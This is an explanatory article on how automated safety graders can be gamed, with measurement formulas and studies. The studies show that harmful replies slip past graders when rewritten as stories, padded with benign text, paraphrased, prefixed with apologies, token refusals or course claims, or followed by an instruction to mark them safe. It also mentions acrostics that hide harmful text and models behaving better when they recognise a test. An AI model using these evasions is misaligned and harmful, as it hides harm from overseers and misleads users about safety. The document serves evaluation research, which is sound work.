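# Gaming automated safety graders to make deployed models appear harmless

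## How an automated safety grade is made

In automated safety grading, one AI model labels another's replies as harmful, as safe or as a refusal. Developers use the labels to estimate how often their products help with things they should not, such as fraud, weapons or self-harm. They publish these estimates as percentages in the reports that accompany new models, and researchers use such percentages to compare safety methods. Many papers call the grading model, or safety grader, a judge. OpenAI calls the one behind its public Safety Evaluations Hub an autograder, according to eWeek.

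Gaming a safety grader means lowering the percentage of harmful labels a system receives without lowering the harm it does to its users. The worry is older than language models. Goodhart's law, a maxim from economic policy, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, applies the law to both safety and ability scores.

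### From prompt to published rate

Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, with single messages asking for something harmful or clearly against the company's usage policy. The messages covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic determined whether each reply facilitated the requested harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the safety and capability report a developer issues with a release, lists the share that did not as 96.34%. Most papers would report the other 3.66% as a harmful-response rate, the share of test prompts that draw a reply graded harmful. When the prompts are attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, researchers call the same figure the attack success rate.

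The choice of prompts can greatly raise or lower the rate. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built its main safety test around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A developer could just as easily choose prompts that its model already handles well.

The tested system usually includes more than the model. A deployer, the company that offers the model to the public, adds a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any user message. Filters may block or replace a reply. A scaffold, the software around the model, splits tasks, calls tools and combines the outputs. Each of these can change what reaches the user, so a rate means little unless the tester states which were in use. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran the tests above without the extra safeguards they use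 in production.

Outside testers faced the same question with Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* explains that when the model's filters detect a request about cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis counted the substitute's answers in its score, while Vals AI published one score that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Those tests measured ability, but safety testers also have to decide which model's replies to count.

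The grader then receives all or part of the reply. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the grader that looks for unnecessary refusals receives at most the first 600 characters of the prompt and the first 1,000 of the reply. These limits are reasonable for detecting refusals, which tend to come early. A harm grader with the same limits would pass a reply whose dangerous part starts after the first 1,000 characters.

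The grader's instructions matter at least as much. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the grader must mark a reply as safe if it refuses, redirects or "stays too vague". In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, the grader must count partial help as harmful if a reader could act on it, even if the reply includes a disclaimer. A half-detailed recipe might well be graded safe under the first set of instructions and harmful under the second.

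Some graders return a score, and a person chooses the score at which a reply counts as harmful. The grader in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) scores each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers count 3 and above as harmful. They also recompute some results with a cutoff of 4, which counts only explicitly prohibited content.

The last step is to count the graded replies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of Chinese-language replies, calculates the unsafe-response rate by dividing the number of unsafe replies by the total number of safe and unsafe replies, and it counts three empty replies as safe refusals. Three empty replies hardly affect the rate, but a system that returned hundreds of them because its software had crashed would look very safe under this rule.

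A developer that tests its own model controls all of these points. A deployer controls the system prompt, the scaffold and often some filters. It also controls the grader if it runs its own test. A paid evaluator usually picks the prompts, the grader and the counting rule, but tests whatever system the client provides.

### Why models grade models

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Know Thy Judge* that people would do this work better, but say that human grading is infeasible at scale. For example, one attack method studied in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single harmful request. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels, a large set for this field, but had to limit them to replies that an automatic grader had already flagged, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget.

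The first automatic tools were classifiers for toxic language and searches for refusal phrases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out that these work poorly on modern replies, which may refuse in part, comply indirectly or open with a safety warning before complying. Testers therefore turned to language models.

A harm classifier is a model trained specifically to detect harmful content. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, whose definitions of harm differ. Llama Guard returns "safe" or "unsafe" under a published list of hazards. ShieldGemma gives a probability for each of four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. WildGuard's categories include privacy and misinformation, so they cover a reply that exposes someone's home address, which doesn't fit neatly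 under any of ShieldGemma's policies. *RAG-Safety-Bench* resolves such differences by majority vote.

A prompted grader is a general chat model with written instructions for grading. It is easy to set up and adapt, but changing one sentence of the instructions can change its verdicts. OpenAI has released models that fall between prompted graders and graders trained for the task. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes models trained to label content under whatever policy the user supplies.

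A refusal grader decides only whether the reply declined the request, not whether the reply was harmful. A model can apologise and then help, or agree and then produce something useless. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) has the same grader judge both refusal and harm for every reply. Refusing a harmless prompt is also a failure, which testers track as over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compares two graders from different model families and finds that they agree closely about over-refusal but differ substantially about harmful compliance, so the harm figure depends more on which grader is used. Testers sometimes treat refusal rates as if they measured harm in the world. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) criticises this habit after reviewing 210 safety tests, 79% of which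 reduce safety to a pass/fail rate.

The same kind of model can also serve as a live filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal model, related to the released ones, that blocks unsafe images and videos as a product generates them. A developer that used the same classifier to filter and to grade would measure almost no harm, because the filter would already have removed every reply the classifier can catch.

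### Two error rates and a formula

A grader's false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful replies that it labels safe. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it labels harmful. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio models, people and a grader labelled the same 500 replies. People labelled 186 harmful, and the grader missed 3 of these, so its FNR was 3/186, or 1.6%. People labelled the other 314 safe, and the grader flagged 43 of these, so its FPR was 43/314, or 13.7%.

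Let h be the true share of harmful replies. The grader flags the harmful ones it catches plus the safe ones it mistakes for harmful:

measured rate = h(1 − FNR) + (1 − h)FPR

For the 500 *SARSteer* replies, h is 37.2% and the formula gives 45.2%, which is the share the grader flagged, so the grader made the audio models look worse than they were.

Here is an invented example of the opposite case. A system gives 1,000 replies, of which 200 are harmful, so h is 20%. The grader has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 5%. It correctly flags 180 of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 safe ones, for a measured rate of 22%. Then something about the replies changes, perhaps only their tone, and the FNR rises to 60%. The grader now flags only 80 of the harmful replies, along with the same 40 safe ones. The measured rate drops to 12%, although users still receive 200 harmful replies.

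*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two errors cancel where h equals FPR/(FPR + FNR). In the invented case, the change lowers that point from 33% to about 8%, so the grader makes the system look safer than it is over a much wider range of true rates.

The bias is correctable in principle. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and it amounts to solving the formula for h:

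h = (measured rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

With a raw rate of 12%, a false positive rate of 5% and the new false negative rate (FNR) of 60%, the correction gives the true rate of 20%. If the tester instead uses an FNR of 10%, measured last year by checking the grader against people, the correction gives 8.2%, which is further from the truth than the raw rate. The correction works only if the error rates hold for the replies being tested.

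This matters most when a system passes or fails on its measured harm rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certification test that estimates the grader's error rates from a small set of human labels and adjusts the pass mark to account for them, with a margin for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 15% harmful. The invented system's 12% passes if taken at face value. With error rates measured on its current replies, the pass mark drops to about 10%, before any margin, and the system fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm rate and the error rates together, also using a few human labels and many automatic ones.

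### Gaming, convenience and accident

The formula is indifferent to motive, and the same drop from 22% to 12% could come about in quite different ways.

Gaming is deliberate when someone makes a change because they know it will lower the measured rate without changing the harm. A developer might discover that its grader passes anything written as a story, then train its model to tell stories. Eiras and colleagues draw a similar line in their experiments between style changes that aren't meant to trick a grader and text added to a reply to fool it.

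Convenient choices are harder to classify. A tester may pick the cheaper grader, or the score threshold that earlier papers used, without checking whether the choice raises or lowers the measured rate. Or a developer may review every reply the grader flagged and remove the false alarms, but not check the replies that passed. Each correction is right and nobody has lied, but in the invented case the measured rate falls from 22% to 18%, below the true 20%.

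Selection can have the same effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes "implicit" judge hacking, where an attack method samples so many replies that a few fool the grader by chance, from "explicit" judge hacking, where the method uses the grader's verdict to guide its search. The researchers stress that nobody designed these methods to exploit graders. The resulting errors exaggerate harm, and because people labelled only flagged replies, the study provides little evidence about harm that graders miss. But a developer that keeps whichever version of a model scores safest is also searching against a grader, and that search favours errors that understate harm.

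Some errors are accidents rather than choices that favour anyone. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. Graders also make mistakes of their own. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 200 replies, half of which the grader had flagged and half of which it had passed. They disagreed with the grader on 14, and in 13 of those the grader had passed a harmful reply. The researchers describe the resulting underestimate as mild, but its size depends on the share of replies the grader passes. If 13 in every 100 passed replies are harmful, a model with a measured rate of harmful replies of 10% has a true rate of about 22%.

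Readers can't tell from a published rate alone which of these happened. The tester's checks and disclosures are better evidence. The main grader in *Before Retrieval Begins* comes from OpenAI, as does one of the tested models, so the researchers had a Claude model regrade all 125 relevant replies from the OpenAI model in case the first grader had been lenient. When Anthropic rewrote part of its test suite for Claude Sonnet 5, it told readers that scores for older models might differ from those in earlier cards. Changing a test is ordinary maintenance if the tester also runs the older models on the new version.

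### When a better score is a real improvement

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with and without a system prompt. Without one, as programmers receive it, the model gave harmless replies to 96.34% of the harmful requests. With a near-final version of the system prompt from claude.ai, the company's consumer product, it did so for 98.54%. The share of longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm that Anthropic judged appropriate throughout also rose with the prompt, from 69% to 90%. But the model refused more of the harmless requests, 0.47% compared with 0.09%.

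A few paragraphs of instructions thus cut the harmful-response rate by more than half. This is not gaming, because claude.ai users get the same instructions. An evaluator can check for gaming by asking whether a user who typed the test prompt would get the kind of reply the grader saw. Quoting 98.54% to a customer buying the model without those instructions would be gaming. Anthropic publishes both figures and urges developers who build on the model without the instructions to add comparable safeguards if their users may include minors or bad actors.

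Two other problems can be mistaken for gaming. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so as to get harmful help from a model whose developer wants it to refuse. The replies are in fact more harmful, and a working grader records more harm. Eiras and colleagues consider a user who makes the model add text to its reply that fools the grader. This lowers the measured rate of harm, but the user is deceiving the developer. The second problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than elsewhere, which OpenAI lists among the limits of its alignment results. The grader may then label every test reply correctly, but users get different replies.

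## Restyled and padded replies

A grader can recognise harm in one kind of writing and miss the same harm in another. Eiras and colleagues tested this in a paper published in March 2025. They used JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests and models' replies, in which three people had labelled each reply. They selected 50 replies that most labellers had called harmful and 50 that most had called safe, and gave all 100 to four harm classifiers. Of the 50 harmful replies, WildGuard missed one, Llama Guard 3 missed two, a classifier made for HarmBench (a standard set of harmful requests) missed six, and ShieldGemma missed 25.

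### The same reply as a story

The researchers then had a language model, Mistral's Nemo, rewrite every reply as a bulleted list, as formal news copy and as a story. They told it to change only the style and to keep the information and keywords. In one published example, a reply about how terrorists might infiltrate a government agency becomes a story about soft-spoken strangers and "digital specters" that describes the same tactics. People who labeled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with them for every list and story and for 99% of the news versions. So when a grader changed its verdict on a rewritten reply, it was almost always making a new mistake or correcting an old one.

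Lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four graders. News copy doubled the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, from 12% to 24%, and hardly affected the others. Stories had the largest effect:

| Grader | Harmful replies missed, of 50 | The same, as stories | Safe replies flagged, of 50 | The same, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
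| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The false negative rate rose by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. WildGuard's rate went from 0.02 to 0.12, and the paper's text mistakenly gives the final rate as the rise.

Suppose that 20% of a model's replies are harmful and that its developer trains it to answer everything as a story. With the error rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier's measured rate would fall from 35% to 24%, ShieldGemma's from 18% to 9% and WildGuard's from 29% to 22%, while Llama Guard 3's would rise from 29% to 34%. Some of each fall is legitimate, because those three graders also raise fewer false alarms about stories, and the HarmBench classifier's rate would move closer to the true 20%. But a rival model with equally harmful replies in plain prose would still score 35% on that classifier, so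 a customer comparing the two would choose the storytelling model even though it is no safer.

These numbers come from only 50 harmful replies, so each reply is worth two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are too many to attribute to chance. WildGuard's five are less certain, because even if every changed verdict went the same way, chance would produce a result that one-sided about once in 16 tries. The rewriting may also have removed some harm that the humans' yes-or-no labels could not capture. For example, a story about breaking into an agency may be harder to act on than a numbered plan, but a person could reasonably call both harmful.

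Restyling would be hard to catch by comparing the test with the product, because the story-telling model would give users the same kind of reply it gave the grader. Someone has to read the stories and compare their own labels with the grader's. Eiras and colleagues restyled replies that other models had produced, so their experiment shows that restyling can fool a grader but gives no evidence that any developer has used it.

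### Harmless text around harmful text

In another part of the study, Eiras and colleagues left each reply intact and surrounded it with benign text. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four graders at the start, then labelled all 100 replies safe, though 50 were harmful. ShieldGemma missed 45 of the harmful replies and Llama Guard 3 missed 14.

The HarmBench classifier still missed only six. It did worse on longer replies, missing 12 when the researchers put a long benign passage after the harmful text, and its false negative rate reached 94% when they extended that passage to thousands of characters. Oddly, ShieldGemma missed fewer replies with a passage at the end only, 14 instead of 25. A developer could not have predicted these results from the graders' published accuracy, but could have found them in an afternoon by running the graders, whose weights are public.

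The researchers also added an instruction for the grader to mark the reply safe. This barely affected the four harm classifiers, but it raised the false negative rate of Selene Mini, a general-purpose grading model from the company Atla, from 6% to 90%. Selene Mini's false positive rate also rose, from 16% to 90%, as if the instruction had reversed its answers. For a model with 20% harmful replies, Selene Mini's measured rate would have gone up to 74%, which no developer would want. Eiras and colleagues argue from this result for graders built specifically for safety. The padding results don't support that so clearly, because Selene Mini missed 42% of the padded harmful replies, fewer than WildGuard or ShieldGemma did.

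### Ordinary rewording

Plain paraphrasing may be enough to change a grader's verdict, without a style as marked as storytelling. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian on several paraphrases of each reply. Between 36% and 75% of the replies that a grader had scored as clearly unsafe had at least one paraphrase that the same grader called safe. Fewer than 1% of the replies it had scored as clearly safe had a paraphrase that it called unsafe.

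A developer could exploit that asymmetry by trying several wordings of each reply and keeping whichever scores safest. This would get many harmful replies rated safe and cause few safe ones to be rated harmful.

The percentages for unsafe replies are probably too high, however. Qwen 1.5, a small model with 4 billion parameters, generated the paraphrases and was also used to filter out those that changed the original meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos tested this filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar. A strict confidence cutoff raised this to 92% but rejected most good pairs. One of the published paraphrases turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and there is some reason to score those differently. In a more worrying pair, a proposal to seclude people with mental disabilities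 from society scored 0.26, where 1 means safe. The same proposal scored 0.87 when it was reworded with a kinder reason, that separating them would protect them and benefit society.

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to repair the graders by training each one to give all the paraphrases of a reply the same score. When they used the average score as the target, the graders became consistent by drifting towards "safe" for everything, and their accuracy fell. A low flip rate therefore doesn't prove that a grader is good, since one that passes every reply never flips. A more cautious target, which drops below the middle of the scores when a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, worked better. It cut the average flip rate of the larger Llama Guard 3 from 45% to 25% and raised its accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled replies from 72.5% to 74.5%.

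The benefit only partly carried over to styles left out of the training, such as legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. For the same grader, flips among clearly unsafe replies in these styles fell from 58% to 37%, while flips among clearly safe ones rose from 6% to 10%. This retraining makes restyling less effective but does not stop it from working, and a developer can always look for a style that the grader's makers did not think of.

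### Replies from unfamiliar models and attacks

Replies can also look unfamiliar to a grader because of the model that wrote them or the attack that drew them out. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which the machine-learning conference ICML accepted in 2026, is the largest human check of this. Its researchers put 100 requests from HarmBench to four open models, ranging from a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion. They used five attack methods:

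- Direct prompting asks the plain question, repeatedly.
- Best-of-N asks many times with random changes to the characters.
- PAIR uses a second model to keep rewording the request in light of the replies.
- GCG adds a string of text that a search procedure has tuned to make the model start agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE tunes such a string with the help of a grader's verdicts.

Human labellers scored 6,642 of the resulting replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so a reply whose instructions would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

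To compare four graders, the researchers built a set of 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. On replies to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 58% of the time for the largest Gemma model. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the topic of the request, and the effects of model, attack and topic interacted. Replies produced by the same attack could be hard to grade on one model and easier on another, so a tester cannot measure a grader's error rate for an attack once and reuse it everywhere.

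A different cutoff would not have helped much. Given a random harmful reply and a random harmless one from Llama 3.1, JailJudge, another of the graders, scored the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The HarmBench classifier does far better on familiar data. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that the classifier agreed with people on 90% of 596 replies from the set its makers had used to validate it. The figure was 83% on the JailbreakBench replies that Eiras and colleagues used, which partly come from HarmBench.

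Unfamiliar replies explain only part of the drop from there to near chance. People labelled only replies that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged, so the harmless half of the balanced set consists entirely of replies that had misled that grader. Ordinary refusals, which graders usually get right, are mostly absent. "A coin flip" therefore describes graders' accuracy on the hard cases, and their accuracy over a whole test would be higher.

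The same filter hides any harm that StrongREJECT missed, the kind of error that would help a developer who wants a low score. The study does find a lot of over-counting. People judged 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged replies (78%) harmless and 1,437 (22%) harmful. The March 2026 preprint swaps these percentages, but the counts fit its report that labels become rarer as the scores go from 1 to 5.

### The precision correction

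*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a simple adjustment for false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged replies that people also call harmful, and the correction multiplies by it:

corrected attack success = measured attack success × precision

Suppose a grader counts one attack as successful on 80 of 100 requests, but people find that only 25% of the flagged replies are harmful. The corrected rate is 80% × 0.25, or 20%. The grader counts a second attack as successful on 50 of the requests, and people find that 70% of those replies are harmful, so its corrected rate is 35%. The second attack is more dangerous, although its measured rate was much lower. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N, which makes thousands of attempts at each request, had the highest measured rate and the lowest corrected rate.

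The researchers also advise against stopping at the first flagged reply. If 22% of flagged replies are truly harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that the attack has produced at least one harmful reply is 22% after one flagged reply and 71% after five.

The correction can never raise the measured rate, which is convenient for developers. In the notation of the earlier formula, measured rate × precision equals h(1 − FNR), the share of replies that are harmful and that the grader caught, so the result excludes any harm the grader missed. In the invented example, a change of tone brought the system's measured rate down to 12% while 20% of its replies remained harmful. Of every 120 flagged replies, 80 are harmful, so the precision is 67% and the corrected rate is 8%. An honest developer who followed published advice and applied the correction would therefore report a rate further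 from the true 20% than the original 12%.

Gao recommends the same correction and warns about this limit. Gao's figures imply that people labelled about 45% of the 596 replies harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 53%. Multiplying that by its precision of 0.835 gives 44%, which is nearly right because the classifier misses very few harmful replies. Gao also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model given a short grading prompt, which flagged only about 8% of the replies. Its precision was 0.94, so the correction hardly changes the figure, and about five in six of the harmful replies remain uncounted. Gao did not tune the prompt, and a better one might have caught more. To account for missed harmful replies, a tester has to divide the corrected rate by 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate. Estimating the FNR requires people to read replies that the grader passed.

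### Easier requests and harder replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* builds two datasets from its labels. One of them, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 of the 100 requests on which the graders were most accurate. This raises average accuracy from 57% to 70%, although a figure caption gives the starting point as 53%. Scores on those requests are more trustworthy, but a developer that tested only on them would leave out the harms that graders handle worst. The researchers suspect that subtle propaganda, for instance, is much harder to grade than explicit violence.

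JudgeStressTest, by contrast, collects 971 replies on which at most one of the four graders agreed with people. To check that these are hard for graders in general, the researchers used three graders to choose difficult replies and tested the fourth on them. One grader's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on replies that the other three had all got wrong. The graders evidently share many errors. They sometimes agreed almost unanimously about a request and were mostly wrong, so a majority vote among them offers limited protection. This dataset is the more useful of the two for anyone buying or building a grader, though it too was filtered with StrongREJECT and so contains no harm that StrongREJECT missed.

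### Graders released since

Newer graders still have this problem, and a newer version isn't always better. *RealGuard* (2026) compares Llama Guard 3 with its successor, Llama Guard 4, on five collections of labelled replies. The older model caught 53.6% of the harmful replies and the newer one 52.5%. Llama Guard 3 had caught 48 of the 50 harmful replies in the JailbreakBench sample, so its false negative rate was about 4% on that sample and 46% on the *RealGuard* collections.

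Language makes a large difference too. *SalamahBench* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard catches 89.0% of unsafe Arabic replies, while Llama Guard 4 catches 23.4% and PolyGuard catches 6.7%. A majority vote of the three catches 28.5%, because the two weak graders outvote the strong one. PolyGuard's accuracy of 59.0% is barely higher than the 57.6% it would score by calling every reply safe.

PolyGuard behaves very differently in Chinese, where it flags 69% of safe replies to disguised requests, according to *Who Judges the Judges?*. That study rewrote harmful requests in 21 ways and tested seven graders on about 35,000 replies from four recent Chinese models. The graders caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe replies. About 20% of all replies were unsafe by the study's labels. Based on their error rates, WildGuard would flag about 7% of all replies, and YuFeng-XGuard, which caught the most unsafe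 replies, would flag about 23%. YuFeng-XGuard's figure is close to the labeled rate partly by luck, because it missed more than a third of the unsafe replies but wrongly flagged enough safe ones to make up the difference.

An acrostic can hide a harmful phrase in the first characters of successive lines, so that no single line looks suspicious. When the request was for such an acrostic, none of the seven graders caught more than 14% of the unsafe replies. Although the user requests the disguise here, the harmful replies that graders miss still make the developer's measured rate of harmful replies too low.

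Part of the shortfall in *Who Judges the Judges?* may be disagreement about what counts as harm. AI models supplied most of the reference labels under a strict internal policy, and experts checked samples. The policy treats a faithful translation of a sentence that praises smoking as unsafe unless the model adds a warning. YuFeng-XGuard passed that reply, while MD-Judge, another of the seven graders, flagged it. A grader trained on a different policy could reasonably pass it, which would raise that grader's error rate in this study.

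There is less evidence about prompted graders. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes a tool that alters replies and checks whether a grader's scores stay stable. The research organisation RAND published the code. In early trials on four graders and four benchmarks, changes in formatting, wording and length caused errors, and no grader was reliable throughout.

Some current graders hold up against particular changes. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed additions to otherwise unchanged replies. Some additions shifted Llama Guard 4's judgments well beyond its noise floor, but none shifted those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b beyond its own.

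## Refusal wording and disclaimers around a harmful reply

Most safe replies to harmful requests are refusals, and many refusals open with an apology. A grader trained on such examples can get most of them right by recognising the apology, without checking whether the rest of the reply is harmful. This shortcut fails when a reply apologises and then gives the harmful answer.

Comparing a grader's verdicts with human labels may not reveal that it relies on apologies. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the example of a human-labelled set in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A grader that checked only for apologies would agree with the human labels on most of that set, and so would one that could recognise harm. To tell the two apart, a tester has to add an apology to a reply without changing anything else.

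### Apologies in head-to-head comparisons

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, of the AI company Cohere, ran this test on 11 chat models. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm, and the researchers collected 2,303 pairs of replies from several models. Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse material. Each grader received two replies to the same prompt and had to pick the safer one or mark a tie.

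In the first test, the grader compared a reply with a copy that began with an apology. The right answer was always a tie. The score was the share of comparisons in which the grader chose the apologetic copy minus the share in which it chose the plain one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97% (the abstract says 98%), GPT-4o 83% and Claude 3 Haiku 67%.

The second test paired replies from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to every reply from one of them. That model's win rate rose by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, 13 with GPT-4o and 10 with Claude 3 Haiku. These effects are much smaller than in the first test, although the apology and the graders were the same.

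The graders had more differences between the replies to judge by in the second test. When two replies are otherwise identical, even a very weak preference for apologies settles every comparison, and the first test counts how often the grader chose the apology, not how strongly it preferred it. The same weak preference rarely matters when one reply gives instructions and the other doesn't. An apology that decided only near-ties, but decided all of them, would score close to 100% on the first test, but in the second it would gain only about as many points as there were near-ties. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also observe that the apology matters more when the replies are similar.

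A fifteen-point shift is still large. It would move two equally safe models from an even split to roughly 65 against 35. It is also far larger than the noise, since rerunning the graders changed win rates by at most 0.6 points. A developer's comparison of a new model version with the previous one probably resembles the first test more than the second, because consecutive versions often give similar replies.

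The effect doesn't always favour the apology. Cohere's own Command R chose the plain copy far more often (a score of −49%), and in the second test a model lost 8 points by apologising. The larger Command R Plus hardly reacted in either test. A developer would therefore need to know which grader was in use. A grader's agreement with human labels would not help the developer predict how it reacts to apologies. Llama 3 70B agreed with the labels most often, on 71% of pairs, and scored 66% on the apology test, while Command R Plus agreed on only 62%.

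Of the other changes the researchers tried, only the order of the two replies mattered more than an apology. Claude 3 Haiku's win rates moved by 29 points depending on which reply came second. A tester can cancel that bias by running every comparison in both orders, but this doesn't remove the effect of an apology, which stays with its reply in either position. Several graders rated a reply less safe, by up to 8 points, when it ended with an invented source. Adding a closing offer of further help or making the text wordier moved win rates by 2 points or less.

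### A token refusal before the harmful text

Most harmful-response rates come from graders that label one reply at a time, and Zhou and colleagues tested eight of these in September 2026. They took 600 replies from JailbreakBench's records of attacks on four models, half of them harmful and half refusals, and wrote nine fixed additions. Six make a harmful reply sound responsible:

- a token refusal, which declines the request and then presents what follows as hypothetical
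- a claim that the material is for a course and an authorised exercise
- a disclaimer
- a reflection on ethics
- a made-up passage of safety reasoning
- a moralising conclusion

The other three make a refusal sound dangerous. A script confirmed that all 2,700 altered replies contained the original text byte for byte, so the alterations can't have removed any harmful content, whereas a language model may have removed some when it turned replies into stories.

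Five of the eight graders are prompted: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus, and GPT-4o-mini, which counts twice because it was run with two rubrics. The other three are Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and a list of refusal phrases. The researchers counted a flip only if the grader had labelled the original reply correctly. To measure the noise floor, they graded each original three times and counted how often the verdicts disagreed. Llama Guard 4's provider did not permit this, so its noise floor comes from repeated gradings of altered replies.

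The table gives the noise floor and the share of correct "harmful" verdicts that three of the additions flipped to "safe", in per cent:

| Grader | Noise floor | Token refusal | Educational claim | Ethical reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 0.5 | 19.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
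| Qwen-Plus | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the general rubric, GPT-4o-mini caught 291 of the 300 harmful replies before the token refusal was added. Afterward, it missed 58 of those 291 but caught two it had previously missed, so its false negative rate rose from 3% to about 22%. If 20% of a model's replies were harmful, this grader would have caught harm in 19.4% of all replies without the token refusal and in 15.7% with it.

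The additions barely changed most graders' verdicts. The same token refusal flipped 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, and none of the nine additions flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's, which is below its noise floor. DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts were so inconsistent that its flips can't be told apart from noise. The graders also had different weaknesses. The educational claim flipped more of Llama Guard 4's verdicts than any other addition did, but it hardly affected GPT-4o-mini.

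Grading each altered reply three times and taking the majority verdict barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate under the token refusal fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 passed 11.9% of the harmful replies that carried the educational claim all three times it graded them, and a tester might well mistake such consistent verdicts for accurate ones.

Both graders did best on malware and hacking requests, where none of their verdicts flipped. The token refusal flipped 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 28 correct verdicts on disinformation and 15 of 34 on sexual content. The educational claim flipped 14 of Llama Guard 4's 40 correct verdicts on privacy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose but not into code. Some of these groups are small, but a developer whose product mostly writes prose has more to gain from these additions than one whose product writes code.

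The effect of the token refusal also depended on which model wrote the reply. It flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39% of harmful replies from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, but on only 8% of those from GPT-4. Additions also changed the order of the four models in the raw scores, but this is weak evidence that they can reorder a safety ranking. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking was already unstable before they added anything, because nearly all the replies from every model in the harmful set were harmful.

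Some additions backfired and made the graders catch more harmful replies. Llama Guard 4 missed 23 of the harmful replies in their original form. With the moralising conclusion added, it caught 16 of those 23 and still caught all the others, perhaps because the conclusion describes the material as dangerous. Adding a disclaimer made Claude Haiku 4.5 catch 10 more harmful replies.

A refusal or a claim about a course arguably changes what the reply asserts, not just its style. Zhou and colleagues therefore report separately on the five additions, four to harmful replies and one to refusals, that only comment and make no new claim. These flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, which is four to five times the noise but much less than the headline figures. The flipped verdicts in the other cases are still errors, because a user who receives harmful instructions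 after a refusal still has the instructions.

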